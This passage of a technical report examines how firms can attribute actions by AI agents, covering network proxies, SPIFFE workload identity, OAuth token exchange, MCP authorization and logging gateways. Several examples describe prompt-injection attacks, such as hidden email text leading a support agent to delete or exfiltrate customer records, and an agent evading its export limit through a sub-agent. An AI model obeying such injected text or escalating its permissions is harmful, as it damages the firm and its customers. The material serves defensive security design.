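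Cittadini and colleagues recommend keeping broad rules at the proxy and detailed ones, such as whether a particular user may modify a particular resource, at the service. The proxy can apply different rules to different web addresses, but it would need changes to apply rules based on the body of a request. So it could block Ana's agents from the customer-records service entirely, while the service would still mostly control whether they can read or delete records.

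The proxy improves revocation. Google adds a revoked user to a special group, and one of the first access rules blocks that group from every resource. Blocking Ana this way would also stop a cloud-hosted agent that uses her login to reach the firm's services, while disabling her VPN account might not. But it would lock Ana out too, and it wouldn't affect an outside service that accepts an API key directly. If a laptop's private key leaks, Google lowers the device's trust level in its inventory, which cuts off or restricts everything that relies on that device's identity.

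Google's engineers had to write a replacement for cURL, a common command-line tool for web requests, and build special tunnels for third-party software that couldn't present certificates. A small firm would probably buy a proxy instead of building one, but some of its agents' harnesses might also have trouble presenting certificates.

#### Telling programs apart on one device

To narrow the four sources further, Rose and colleagues describe running approved applications in sandboxes, compartments that separate them from the rest of the laptop. The proxy refuses requests from anything else. If each of Ana's agents had its own sandbox and its own credential, the proxy could tell them apart, but the firm would have to maintain and secure those sandboxes on every laptop.

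Their guide also suggests comparing requests with past behaviour. If someone in human resources normally opens 20 to 30 employee records a day, the system might raise an alert when requests exceed 100. This is harder when the employee has agents, since an agent might reasonably read several hundred records in a few minutes to prepare a report. The firm would want separate thresholds for the person and each agent, but it can't apply them until it can tell who made each request.

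Rose and colleagues wrote before language-model agents were common, but they discussed software agents that help manage network security. They said that how these agents should authenticate themselves was an open issue, and warned that an agent might need only an API key where a person would need more than one proof of identity. Later systems issue certificates to individual programs, which gives a proxy a better credential to check than an API key.

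### What network limits still do well

Network controls are still useful. Suppose a sentence in an email causes the support agent to try to send the customer list to an attacker's server. The agent has a valid key, so the customer-records service lets it read the list. If the firm's firewall allows the agent's server to contact only a few approved addresses, the connection to the attacker fails. This block doesn't depend on which user the agent was serving or whether the request was legitimate.

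This kind of limit suits the support agent because it probably needs only a few destinations and nobody browses the web from its server. The limit is harder to apply to Ana's laptop, because a list of destinations strict enough for her mail agent would stop her from doing much of her own work, unless the agent has a separate machine. The limit also can't stop an agent from misusing a destination it needs. For example, an attacker could persuade the mail agent to email the customer list instead of uploading it.

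Limits on a laptop work only if its traffic passes through the gateway. NIST notes that a firewall or proxy there can filter malicious traffic when a user tries to visit a harmful site by mistake, but split tunnelling would prevent this filtering. Another network connection on the same laptop could also let traffic bypass the gateway. Some VPN software can switch off other connections and lock its settings, but an agent with administrator rights might be able to undo this.

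When the firm can't decrypt traffic, Rose and colleagues suggest examining details such as source and destination addresses for signs of an attacker or malicious software. A support agent that had only contacted two servers would stand out if it tried to contact a third.

A private network also reduces the number of people who can attack a service. NIST points out that if a server accepts only VPN connections, outsiders can't probe it for weaknesses or guess its passwords. A thief who copied an API key for that server would also need access to the private network to use it.

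## What workload identity proves about an agent

An API key shows that the sender has a particular string, and a VPN address shows at most which machine a request came from. Neither identifies the program that sent the request, which is what workload identity is meant to do. Software that the firm trusts checks what is running on a machine, then gives the program a short-lived certificate or token that names it. The program doesn't need a stored secret to get one, so there may be no long-lived key in a configuration file for a thief or another agent to copy.

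The main open standard for workload identity is SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone). *AI Identity* rates it the most mature option for authenticating agents.

### A name for the support agent

The SPIFFE project defines a format for program names, a format for documents that prove those names, and an interface through which a program requests its documents. It also maintains SPIRE, software that implements the standard. In SPIFFE, the example firm's support agent might have this name:

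`spiffe://firm.example/host/server-1/support-agent`

The first part, "firm.example", is the trust domain, which covers all the programs whose identities the firm's SPIRE server issues. The firm chooses the rest. Anthropic's *Use WIF with SPIFFE* lists a host name followed by a service name as a common pattern for programs that run directly on a server or virtual machine.

The firm could put "omar" at the end of the name, but that wouldn't tie the name to Omar. SPIRE would issue that name to any program that met the registered conditions, whoever was using the program.

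### How SPIRE checks the machine and the program

An administrator first registers the name with the SPIRE server, along with the conditions a program must meet to receive it. The support agent, for example, might have to run on a particular server under an operating-system account that no other program uses.

Each machine also runs a SPIRE helper program. (SPIRE's own term for it is "agent", but it has nothing to do with AI.) SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts* describes the process in detail, and for the support agent it would go roughly like this:

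1. The helper proves to the SPIRE server which machine it is on. On an AWS machine, it presents an identity document from AWS, and the server asks AWS to confirm it. Elsewhere, the helper can use a private key in a security chip, or a join token that works only once.
2. The server gives the helper its own identity and the list of program names that it may issue on that machine.
3. The helper obtains certificates for those names from the server and keeps them ready.
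4. The support agent contacts the helper through a local connection and requests its identity, without presenting a password or key.
5. The helper asks the operating system which process is calling, then looks up details such as the process's user ID or file path.
6. If these match the registered conditions, the helper gives the support agent its certificate.

Attestation means checking evidence about a program and its machine before issuing the program an identity. The evidence comes from AWS and the operating system, not from the support agent, so the agent can't impersonate "mail-agent" by writing a different name, as it could with an "X-User" header. But the identity is only as reliable as the server's security, because someone with full control of the server can start any program under the right account.

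Attestation also reveals little about what the agent will do. Checking a program's file path doesn't verify what the file contains. Checking a hash of the file would detect a replaced program, but probably not a change to the agent's standing instructions, which developers often keep in a separate file. *AI Identity* describes workload identity as authenticating the container, not the content. If an email tricks the support agent into deleting records, the agent still passes every check.

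### Certificates, tokens and renewal

A SPIFFE identity document can be a certificate or a signed token.

The certificate comes with a private key, and programs use the two for mutual TLS. When Ana's browser opens a secure website, usually only the website proves its identity with a certificate. In mutual TLS, the client does too. The support agent sends its certificate and signs part of the opening exchange with its private key. The service checks the signature, confirms that an authority it trusts issued the certificate, and reads the agent's name from it. A thief who copies only the certificate can't produce the signature.

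The token is a JSON Web Token (JWT), a signed list of labelled fields. One for the support agent might contain the following.

| Field | Example value | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| iss | The firm's SPIRE server | Identifies who issued the token |
| sub | `spiffe://firm.example/host/server-1/support-agent` | Names the program |
| aud | The customer-records service | Names the service that should accept it |
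| iat | 10:00:00 | Gives the time of issue |
| exp | 10:05:00 | Gives the time it expires |

None of these fields identifies a user. The five-minute lifetime is SPIRE's default, according to Anthropic, and a sample token in OpenAI's documentation has the same lifetime. A small utility can fetch a new token before the old one expires and write it to a file for the agent to read.

Unlike the certificate, the token works for anyone who copies it. The damage is limited because the copy soon expires and services not named in its "aud" field should reject it.

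### Using the identity at an outside service

An outside service has its own accounts and doesn't recognize the firm's names for its programs. With workload identity federation, the service trusts tokens from the firm's identity system and exchanges them for its own short-lived access tokens.

Anthropic's *Workload Identity Federation* explains how a customer sets this up for calls to its Claude models. An administrator registers the system that signs the firm's tokens, creates a service account, and writes a rule that connects them. The rule might let a token with the support agent's SPIFFE name act as the account "support-agent".

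When the support agent's harness needs to call Claude, it sends Anthropic its SPIFFE token. Anthropic checks the token's signature against the firm's public keys and compares its fields with the rule. Anthropic then returns an access token, which the harness attaches to its requests. The harness repeats the exchange before the access token expires, so the firm doesn't have to store an Anthropic API key.

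The rule can set the access token's lifetime from one minute to 24 hours, with a default of one hour. Anthropic also caps that lifetime at twice the remaining life of the identity token it received, though never below one minute. A fresh five-minute SPIFFE token therefore gives at most ten minutes of access. By default, Anthropic accepts an identity token with a unique ID only once, so a thief can't reuse one that the harness has already exchanged. But Anthropic's *WIF reference* specifies that the access token is a bearer token, so anyone with a copy can use it until it expires.

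#### Which requests the log covers

Anthropic's *Secure access to the Claude Platform with Workload Identity Federation* (June 2026) announced that the feature was generally available and that its audit logs record every exchange and request against the service account. This is clearly better than a shared API key, but the logged requests are calls to the model. If the support agent deletes a customer record, it sends that request to the customer-records service, which may still receive only a static API key.

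The firm needs federation at that service too. Some services already offer it. Google Cloud's *Configure Workload Identity Federation with AWS or Azure VMs* explains how programs on AWS can use short-lived tokens to access Google Cloud. Claude Tag, a beta product from Anthropic in which Claude works in Slack channels, can also call Google Cloud this way. Its token names the customer's organisation and the agent, which has a separate identity for each channel. If all four employees used one channel, the agent's identity alone wouldn't show which of them had made a request.

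An outside service can also combine identities that the firm has kept separate. The *Codex federation rule reference*, which covers access to OpenAI's coding agent, allows one rule to map many programs to a single account. OpenAI recommends separate rules for customers who want clearer attribution. The account can also belong to a person. If the firm mapped a program to Ana's user account, the program would impersonate Ana, even though it had started with its own identity.

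#### Secrets that remain

Federation doesn't always remove the last stored secret. WSO2, an identity software company, has a tutorial on connecting agents to Claude "without any static API keys", but in the tutorial's first step the agent logs in to WSO2's server with an ID and a secret. Someone who steals that secret may be able to obtain Claude tokens in the agent's name, even though there is no Anthropic key to steal. Anthropic warns that federation is only as strong as the identity provider that signs the token.

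Anthropic's client software looks for an API key in the program's settings before it tries federation. If the firm sets up federation but forgets to remove the old key, the agent will keep using it.

Anthropic and OpenAI both require the token for these exchanges and don't accept SPIFFE certificates, so the agent loses the protection of having to prove that it holds a private key.

### Support from Microsoft, HashiCorp and Block

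#### Microsoft Entra Agent ID

Entra is Microsoft's system for managing company accounts. Its Agent ID feature, which Microsoft now lists as generally available, gives agents their own type of account. Each agent can have a sponsor, a person or group accountable for it. Investigators can contact the sponsor, who isn't necessarily the user who requested a particular action.

An agent identity has no credentials of its own. A template called a blueprint holds them for every agent created from it. *Entra Agent ID from a Security Perspective* (2026), by the security testing firm Compass Security, describes a two-step exchange. The blueprint uses its credential to get a token for one agent, and the agent identity then exchanges that token for one the target service will accept. Compass Security points out that someone who steals the blueprint's credential may be able to act as any of its agents.

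Separate names in the log are therefore weaker evidence of which agent acted than they seem. In one of Microsoft's examples, three retail agents run in the same environment and have separate identities under one blueprint. An attacker who took over one agent and could reach the blueprint's credential could probably make requests under another agent's name. Microsoft recommends separate blueprints for agents that don't already share a risk of compromise.

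Blueprints can also use static secrets, but Microsoft advises customers to use them only for development and testing. For production, it prefers certificates or managed identities, which leave the customer no secret to store.

A Microsoft FAQ says that audit logs don't distinguish agents from other identities by default, so an investigator has to look up the IDs. But another Microsoft guide describes an "agentType" field that marks agents and a "blueprintId" field that links each agent to its blueprint. Without these fields, an investigator can still use the ID in the log to find the right agent, but the search takes longer.

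#### HashiCorp Vault

Vault stores secrets such as passwords and keys and gives them to programs permitted to use them. Vault Enterprise, the paid version, added SPIFFE login in release 1.21, according to HashiCorp's *SPIFFE*. Release 2.0 added the ability to issue SPIFFE tokens to programs that have logged in by other means. For SPIFFE login, Vault only checks the identity, according to HashiCorp's *SPIFFE auth method*. SPIRE or another system must issue it first.

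The support agent could use its SPIFFE identity to log in to Vault without a password and collect a short-lived database credential. If it collected the customer-records service's static API key instead, Vault could log which program had requested the key, but the service would still receive only the key. The agent's copy of the key would also keep working after its SPIFFE identity expired.

HashiCorp separates identity from authorization and from delivery of the credential. SPIFFE contributes mainly to authentication, so the service still needs rules about what the agent may do and a log of what it did. Palo Alto Networks' *Why Cryptographically Verifiable SPIFFE Identity is Key to Scaling AI Agents* (2026) does not make these distinctions when it claims that the company's SPIFFE-based product ensures that every agent action is "authenticated, authorized, and fully auditable".

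#### Block

The payments company Square, now called Block, has used workload identity to replace static keys. Square's *AWS OIDC Authentication with SPIFFE* explains that applications had been reaching AWS with stored credentials that the company rarely, if ever, replaced. The new system exchanges SPIFFE tokens for AWS credentials, and an application's owner only has to make a simple configuration change.

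Block later designed another system for agents, User Identity Delegation, which lets a service consider the user, the software acting for that user and the limits of that software's authority together. Block's *Who's Asking* argues that a service can't fully tell who is making a request if it sees only "the user" or only "the agent". This is Block's account of its own design, not a test of how well it works. But Block already had experience with workload identity and still saw a need for a system that also named the user.

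### Several users or agents behind one name

For example, the service receives the same SPIFFE name from the support agent whichever of the four employees asks, so even a perfect attestation doesn't identify which of them made the request.

The firm could register a separate identity for each employee's use of the agent. Microsoft describes a similar pattern for Entra, with one agent identity per user or department, and considers it suitable for tens to low hundreds of identities. Four identities would be easy, but a large company with several shared agents could need thousands, as it could with API keys.

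Separate identities also help less if one process can use all four. OpenAI's SPIFFE instructions describe how a program with more than one SPIFFE name requests a specific one. As with separate API keys, the support agent could pick Mei's identity while working for Omar, and SPIRE could not detect it. To prevent this, the firm could run a separate copy of the agent for each employee, each under its own operating-system account, and let employees reach only their own copy.

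The same problem arises when two agents share a process. Suppose a desktop program runs Ana's mail agent and spreadsheet agent in one process. The SPIRE helper uses the operating system to identify the calling process, which is the same for both agents, so either agent can use any identity that the process can obtain. The program could label its internal log entries "mail" and "spreadsheet", but SPIRE wouldn't have checked those labels.

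Copies of one agent on different machines may also share a name. *AI Identity* suggests that workload identity can distinguish thousands of running copies, but this depends on how the firm registers them. In Kubernetes, a system that runs programs in groups called pods, a firm can base SPIFFE names on individual pods, as HashiCorp's *Better together* shows. Microsoft advises against giving each identical copy its own Entra identity because it sees no benefit for auditing or access control. That seems reasonable for copies that do the same job, but if an attacker compromises one copy, investigators will need details other than the shared name, such as the machine's address, to identify it.

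### Agents on a laptop

Ana's personal agents are harder to separate than programs on a server because they share her operating-system account with her browser, command line and any scripts she writes.

If the SPIRE helper identifies programs by user ID, all three of Ana's agents match. It could also check each program's file path, using a SPIRE setting mentioned in Anthropic's guide. But many agents run on an interpreter such as Python. If Ana's agents all use the same copy of Python, the operating system may report the same path for each one, and for any Python script she runs by hand.

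Even if the helper tells the agents apart, they may be able to read one another's tokens. OpenAI recommends making the token file readable only by the program that needs it. But ordinary file permissions usually apply to accounts, not to individual programs within an account. Ana and her code agent can then also read a file that her mail agent can read. The code agent could copy the mail agent's token and use it until it expired.

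1Password, which sells password management software, argues that a service should be able to tell which agent is acting, for whom, whether it has permission, and whether anyone can prove this later. When everything on the laptop runs under one account, the laptop can help identify the user an agent is acting for, but can't reliably identify the agent.

The remedy is the same isolation that separate API keys needed, such as giving each agent its own operating-system account and registering a SPIFFE name for each. This takes more work on a laptop than on a server, and developers may resist it because they want a code agent to have the same files and tools they use. If Ana is the laptop's administrator, isolation also doesn't stop her from starting another program in the mail agent's account.

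At the example firm, a request could come from the following sources, assuming nobody has copied a credential from one account to another.

| Setup | Name in the log | Possible sources |
|---|---|---|
| Support agent under its own server account | Support agent | 4 |
| Ana and her three agents under her laptop account | One shared name | 4 |
| Ana's mail and spreadsheet agents in one isolated process | One shared name | 2 |
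| Ana's mail agent isolated by itself | Mail agent | 1 |

The first and last rows match the results for separate API keys. Workload identity doesn't narrow the count any further, but it makes the assumption about copying easier to believe, especially on a well-run server, because the credentials are short-lived and the agent doesn't start with a secret.

### What mutual TLS leaves behind

Suppose the support agent connects to the customer-records service with mutual TLS and a record disappears. The deletion is logged under the support agent's identity, but the firm insists that its agent never requested it. Mutual TLS let the service verify that it was connected to the agent, but the service's operator may not be able to prove to anyone else what the agent sent.

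The agent signs only part of the opening exchange with its private key, before it sends any request. The two sides then agree on secret session keys, which protect everything that follows. The service can use these keys to check that a request came from the program at the other end and that nobody altered it on the way. But because the service has the same keys, it could have produced the same protected data itself. Its log entry is therefore its own account of what happened, which the agent has not signed.

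Non-repudiation means having evidence that stops a sender from credibly denying that they sent a message. To get it, the agent would have to sign each request with a private key that the service doesn't have. The service would have to store each request with its signature and the certificate, because a short-lived certificate will have expired by the time anyone investigates. An outside expert could then check that the holder of the support agent's key had signed a request to delete that record, but the signature wouldn't show whether Omar or Mei had asked for the deletion.

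An unsigned log may be good enough for an investigation inside the firm, as long as the firm trusts whoever runs the service and nobody has altered the entries. Signatures matter more when two companies disagree about who was at fault.

A proxy in front of the service makes the evidence less direct. The encrypted connection may end at the proxy, which then passes the agent's certificate to the service in a header. In this setup, HashiCorp's Vault relies on the proxy to establish which program connected. HashiCorp tells customers to make sure the proxy fully verifies the client and connects securely to Vault, ideally with mutual TLS.

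#### The status of WIMSE

Teleport's *What SPIFFE Answers for Workload Identity and What It Doesn’t* lists other problems that SPIFFE leaves open, including how to keep a record of the original caller when a request passes through five services, and how to prove an identity to another company's cloud with a token that the recipient can't reuse. Teleport sells access-control software, but the first problem does apply to the support agent. Once the agent calls a second program, the customer-records service may receive only that program's identity.

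In March 2024, the Internet Engineering Task Force set up a working group, Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments (WIMSE), to address such gaps. In April 2026, *AI Identity* rated WIMSE and SPIFFE together as production-ready for identity but not for authorization. That rating fits SPIFFE, which companies already use, better than it fits WIMSE's newer work. The survey also found that AIMS, an agent-identity design that individual authors had submitted to the group, mostly combined existing standards and still had unfinished security sections.

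Companies are combining existing standards themselves. Red Hat's *Wiring zero trust identity for AI agents* (2026) pairs SPIFFE with token exchange, using each to solve a different problem. The post appears on a blog for technologies still in development, which Red Hat says aren't part of its supported products unless it states otherwise.

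## Tokens that name both the user and the agent

Token exchange, which Red Hat pairs with SPIFFE, can put a user's name and an agent's name in the same token. It extends OAuth 2.0, the standard behind most screens that ask whether an app may access your account.

### How OAuth gives an agent access

Suppose the support agent needs to correct a record for Ana, and the customer-records service accepts OAuth tokens. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open protocol for connecting agents to tools and data. The steps in Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) are typical of OAuth:

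1. The agent sends a request without a token. The service refuses it and tells the agent how to find the authorization server, the program that issues tokens for the service.
2. The agent directs Ana's browser to that server, along with the agent's client ID, the service's address and the scopes the agent wants.
3. Ana logs in and approves the request.
4. The authorization server sends the browser back to the agent with a short-lived code.
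5. The agent trades the code for an access token. It also reveals a secret whose hash it sent in step 2, so a thief who intercepted the code can't use it.
6. The agent attaches the token to each request it makes to the service.

Ana never gives the agent her password. On every request, the service checks that an authorization server it trusts issued the token, that the token hasn't expired, that it is meant for this service (its "audience"), and that its scope covers the operation. Under MCP's rules, the service returns a 401 error if the token is invalid or expired, and a 403 error if its scope is too narrow.

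The audience check stops one service from using Ana's token at another. Without this check, the operator of a calendar tool that received her token might be able to use it to read customer records. *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization* (Dissanayaka, 2026) attributes the stricter MCP rules of July 2026 partly to past confusion over audiences.

An ordinary OAuth token can already identify both the user and the agent. The standard *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, defines a "client_id" field for the software that requested the token. This field can appear beside "sub", the subject, which here is Ana. If the support agent has its own client ID and the service logs both fields, the firm can tell that the agent acted for Ana.

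But a client ID often identifies a product rather than a single agent. MCP now prefers client IDs that are web addresses, from which the authorization server can fetch a description of the software. The OpenID Foundation (2026) notes that the server can use such metadata to decide which agents to allow. Ana's mail and spreadsheet agents may well still share a client ID if they run in the same desktop program. An older method, which MCP has deprecated but still permits, lets any program register itself and receive an ID. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* criticises this method for creating large numbers of anonymous clients.

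### Exchanging two tokens for one

With token exchange, a token can name the agent separately from the software that requested it. To act for Ana, the support agent sends the authorization server two tokens. The subject token identifies Ana, and the agent's server might have received it when she logged in. The actor token identifies the agent and could be its SPIFFE token. The agent also specifies the service it will call and the scopes it needs.

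The authorization server validates both tokens and decides whether this agent may act for Ana. Her token can help with that decision, because an optional field called "may_act" names a party that may act for her. If the server agrees, it issues a new token. Decoded, the token might contain this:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.firm.example",
  "aud": "https://records.example",
  "exp": 1796119500,
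  "scope": "records:read records:write",
  "sub": "ana@firm.example",
  "act": {
    "sub": "spiffe://firm.example/host/server-1/support-agent"
  }
}
```

Here "sub" names Ana and "act" names the support agent as the current actor. The "exp" value is 10:05 UTC on 1 December 2026, in seconds since the start of 1970. The authorization server signs the token, so the agent can't change either name without invalidating the signature. This is the token's main advantage over the "X-User" header, which the agent writes itself.

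If the service logs both names, the log shows which of the four possible users the support agent was acting for. The service can also apply each user's permissions. If Omar persuades the model to request payment details that only Mei may see, the service can still refuse because "sub" names Omar.

The agent could still attach Mei's credential to Omar's request, as it could with a separate key for each employee, but only while it holds a valid token for Mei. Ordinary code that stores each conversation's token separately would reduce the risk further.

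### When the agent disappears from the record

Suppose the support agent sends the authorization server only Ana's token. Jones and colleagues explain that delegation is then impossible. The new token still has Ana in "sub" but has no "act" field, and the agent is impersonating her. At most, the authorization server can identify the program that requested the token.

Sending an actor token doesn't guarantee that the issued token will contain an "act" field, because under the standard that depends on the authorization server's policy. To find out whether the firm has delegation or impersonation, an administrator should therefore decode an issued token, not just read the agent's settings.

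For a request that the support agent makes for Ana, the service's log leaves these possibilities:

| Name or names in the log | Possible sources |
|---|---|
| The support agent | 4 |
| Ana (impersonation) | 5 |
| Ana and the support agent (delegation) | 1 |

With impersonation, the log shows only the user, so an action has five possible sources. The support agent's own API key leaves four, even though it is a cruder credential. Impersonation is convenient because an older service that only supports users can accept the token without any changes. An authorization server can also limit the token to a short time, a narrow scope or a single use, but the log still doesn't show the agent.

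Delegation works just as well for Ana's personal agents if each has its own actor token. But if her code agent can copy the mail agent's actor token from a file, it can obtain a properly signed token that names the wrong agent.

### Chains of agents

Suppose the support agent asks a separate report agent to summarise a customer's history for Ana. The report agent needs its own token for the customer-records service. It presents the token it received from the support agent as the subject token and adds its own actor token. The relevant part of the new token might then be:

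```json
{
  "sub": "ana@firm.example",
  "act": {
    "sub": "report-agent",
    "act": {
      "sub": "support-agent"
    }
  }
}
```

The outermost "act" names the current actor, the report agent. The "act" nested inside it names the support agent, which acted earlier. A longer chain would have more layers, with the earliest actor innermost. An investigator can read them from the inside out to see how Ana's request reached the service.

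RFC 8693 requires the service to base access decisions only on the current actor and the token's top-level fields, such as the user, audience and scope, not on earlier actors. A firm that distrusts the support agent therefore can't rely on the service to reject tokens that list the agent as an earlier actor. The authorization server has to refuse the agent's request for its own token.

This rule could let an agent get around its own limits. Suppose the support agent isn't allowed to export records but the report agent is. The support agent could ask the report agent to export them, and the service would check only whether Ana and the report agent have permission, which they both do.

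To prevent this, the authorization server should narrow the scope at each step, so that each token's permissions are a subset of those in the token before it. If Ana may read, change and export records, the support agent's token might allow it only to read and change them. The report agent's token could then allow reading, changing or both, but not exporting. To write a summary, the report agent needs only to read the records.

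RFC 8693 lets a program ask for a narrower scope but doesn't require every exchange to narrow it. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* found no clear mechanism for narrowing authority when agents start sub-agents.

One token for several services can also grant more access than intended. If the support agent requests "read" and "delete" for both the records service and the mail service, it is requesting both permissions at each service, including permission to delete customer records. An agent that needs to read customer records and delete old drafts should get a separate token for each service.

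RFC 8693 also has no interoperable rules for preserving, extending, disclosing or validating an actor chain, as *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) points out. The paper proposes six profiles, including versions that disclose the full chain or only a subset. Partial disclosure would let a firm hide its internal programs from an outside service, but investigators at that service would learn less from the log.

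### Tying a token to a key

An agent could also hand its token to a sub-agent without an exchange, or a thief could copy it. If it is a bearer token, the service will accept it from the sub-agent or the thief. RFC 8693 lets implementers decide whether the sender must prove anything beyond holding the token.

Two other standards tie a token to a private key, so a copy of the token alone is useless. In RFC 8705, which uses mutual TLS, the authorization server puts a hash of the agent's certificate in the token, and the service compares it with the certificate the agent presents when it connects.

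RFC 9449 defines Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), which works without client certificates. The agent creates a key pair, and the authorization server puts a hash of the public key in the token. For each request, the agent uses the private key to sign a short message containing the request's method and address, the time, a unique ID and a hash of the token. The service checks the signature and confirms that the public key matches the hash in the token.

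An attacker who tricks Ana's mail agent into emailing its token to an outside address still can't produce these signatures. The protection fails if the attacker also gets the private key, so the key should be in a security chip or somewhere else the agent's tools can't read. The protection also fails if the attacker controls the agent, because the agent can sign any request the attacker wants.

DPoP signatures also provide some of the evidence that mutual TLS doesn't. If the service keeps the signed message for a DELETE request to a record's address, it has evidence beyond its own log entry that the key's holder requested the deletion. But the signature doesn't cover the request body, so if an API uses one address for every operation, the signature wouldn't show whether the agent asked to read the record or delete it.

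### The Model Context Protocol in December 2026

Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million downloads of MCP's developer kits a month. Automated software builds probably account for many of these, but MCP's rules still affect a lot of agents. The first version of MCP had no authentication.

The 28 July 2026 version was still current in December. The Model Context Protocol (2026) roadmap, updated in November, moved the target for the next release from December 2026 to 30 March 2027.

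Authorization is optional in the July version. An MCP server is a program that offers tools to agents. Servers that agents reach over HTTP should follow the OAuth steps. Servers that run on the same machine as the agent and communicate through standard input and output should instead take credentials from their environment, which can mean an API key in a settings variable. The roadmap acknowledges that existing servers rely on pasted API keys and long-lived refresh tokens, which agents use to obtain new access tokens.

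An MCP server must reject tokens meant for other services and must not pass on the ones it receives. So if Ana's agent calls an MCP server that calls the customer-records service, the MCP server needs another credential for the second call. If it uses its own API key, the names of Ana and her agent don't reach the customer-records service. RFC 8693 covers this case, and its first example shows a service trading a user's token for one that a second service will accept. But the July version doesn't include RFC 8693, RFC 8705 or RFC 9449 in its list of standards.

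Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, counts six refinements in the July version and considers none of them fundamentally new. For example, when a response names the authorization server that sent it, the agent's software must check that the name matches the server it expected. Credentials also remain tied to the authorization server that issued them. These changes make it harder to confuse one authorization server with another, but they don't give the service a separate name for the acting agent.

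MCP's developers plan to address this by finishing the protocol's DPoP specification and defining how agents should use workload identity federation and token exchange. Their post introducing the roadmap describes current authorization as "built around a person approving access in a browser" and notes that more callers now work for absent users or give narrower authority to sub-agents. The working group for these changes was still forming in November, and the roadmap describes its plans as current thinking, not firm commitments.

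#### The identity assertion grant

One part of that plan is already in use. Suppose another company runs a customer-records service with its own authorization server, which doesn't accept the firm's tokens directly. Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell (2026) propose the Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant (ID-JAG) for this situation in an Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) draft.

Ana logs in through the firm's identity provider, the system that handles employee logins. Her agent's software gets a signed assertion about her from the identity provider and exchanges it for an access token at the other company's authorization server. Atlassian explains that the assertion is for one authorization server, which still controls its own access tokens.

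MCP uses this grant in Enterprise-Managed Authorization, an optional extension that the Model Context Protocol announcement describes as stable. Okta was the first identity provider to support it. Claude and Visual Studio Code can use it to connect to services from companies such as Asana, Atlassian and Figma.

The underlying grant was still an IETF working-group draft. Its fourth revision, from May 2026, was due to expire on 22 November. IETF drafts expire after about six months unless updated, so that date alone doesn't mean the work was abandoned.

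The extension makes it harder for Ana to connect a personal account to a work tool by accident, which would put the wrong account in the log. It also gives the firm one record of who has access to which services. But Ana no longer approves each connection. According to Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization*, the IT or security team sets the policy instead. A token issued this way is weaker evidence that Ana wanted an agent to use a service, because she may not have known the agent had access to it.

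#### Drafts on agents acting for users

*OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) addresses a gap in existing standards, which define the "act" field but no consistent way to represent the actor across different kinds of tokens or to classify what kind of entity it is. If the firm's identity provider described the support agent in one format and the customer-records service expected another, the service could fail to read the agent's name.

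Another McGuinness draft, *Identity Continuation Assertion for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (2026), deals with users who leave before the work is finished. Suppose Omar asks for a long report and goes home, and the agent later needs a service it hasn't contacted yet. The draft proposes a short-lived token, tied to its sender, that would let the identity provider issue a new ID-JAG without Omar being there.

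Both proposals, like the one by Prasad and colleagues, are individual drafts, which anyone can submit and which don't represent agreement within the IETF. A firm choosing a system in December 2026 could build on RFC 8693 itself, but it might have to change its software later if it adopted one of these drafts.

### What a valid token leaves uncertain

The names in a token are only as reliable as the authorization server that signed it. Someone who took over the firm's server could issue a token naming Ana and the support agent when neither had done anything. A server that accepts an agent's own description of itself as the actor could also issue a token naming the wrong agent. The signature would be valid in both cases. RFC 8693 sets no requirements for the trust model, so two systems that support it may check agents very differently.

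It also warns against letting programs exchange tokens without authenticating themselves. If the authorization server allows this, someone who steals one of Ana's tokens may be able to exchange it for tokens that other services accept.

Even an accurate token helps attribute an action later only if someone records the names in it. A service may check "sub", audience, expiry and scope but ignore the "act" field and log only Ana. The log then leaves five possible sources, as it would under impersonation. GitHub's and OpenAI's audit logs, for example, each list only one actor. Before relying on delegation, the firm should make a test request and check that both names appear in the service's log. If only one does, a token ID in the log may still help, provided the authorization server recorded which user and agent that token named.

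Scopes are usually broader than tasks. Ana wants the support agent to correct one phone number, but the scope "records:write" might let it change every customer record she can change. A service could define narrower scopes, but agents would then have to ask users for approval more often.

Tokens can also gain permissions during a task. Under MCP's rules, when a service rejects a request because the scope is too narrow, the agent combines the scopes it previously requested with the ones it now needs. This preserves permissions the agent still needs, but may also preserve ones it no longer needs. An agent that starts by reading records and later has to change one could end up with a token that allows both, even if the rest of its work only requires reading.

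A valid token also doesn't protect against prompt injection. Suppose Omar asks the support agent to summarise a customer's email, and hidden text in the email tells the agent to delete the customer's record. The agent sends the request with Omar's valid token, whose scope includes deletion, and can prove that it holds the private key. The service deletes the record and correctly logs that the support agent acted for Omar.

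Someone reading that log might blame Omar, who asked only for a summary. A log that names him makes that mistake easier, because with a shared key nobody would have known which employee to suspect. A read-only token would have prevented the deletion. The firm could also require Omar to confirm deletions outside the conversation, so that text in an email can't supply the confirmation.

### Recording both names at a gateway

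Many services accept only API keys. The firm can still record both the user and the agent by putting a gateway between its agents and the service. This gateway is a program that handles individual API requests, unlike a VPN gateway, which handles network traffic. If the gateway holds the service's key and never shows it to the agents, it is also a credential broker.

Suppose Omar asks the support agent to delete a duplicate record. The agent sends the request to the gateway with a token that names both Omar and the agent. The gateway checks the token and logs both names, the operation, the time and a new request number, such as 7731. It then replaces the token with the API key and forwards the request, so the customer-records service receives the key but not the token.

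The gateway can connect the two logs by sending 7731 in a header, if the service records that header. Some services create their own request ID and return it with the response, and the gateway can add that ID to entry 7731. An investigator who finds the deletion in the service's log can then look up that number or ID in the gateway's log and find Omar and the support agent.

| | Service's log | Gateway's log |
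|---|---|---|
| Credential | The gateway's API key | Omar's delegation token |
| User | Not recorded | Omar |
| Agent | Not recorded | Support agent |
| Operation | Delete record | Delete record |
| Request number | 7731 | 7731 |

The gateway should write its log entry before it forwards the request. If it waited for the response and crashed before writing the entry, the service might delete the record and the gateway would have no evidence of who requested the deletion. If the service neither records the gateway's number nor returns its own, the firm has to match log entries by time and operation. That might work for one unusual deletion but not for hundreds of similar requests in the same minute.

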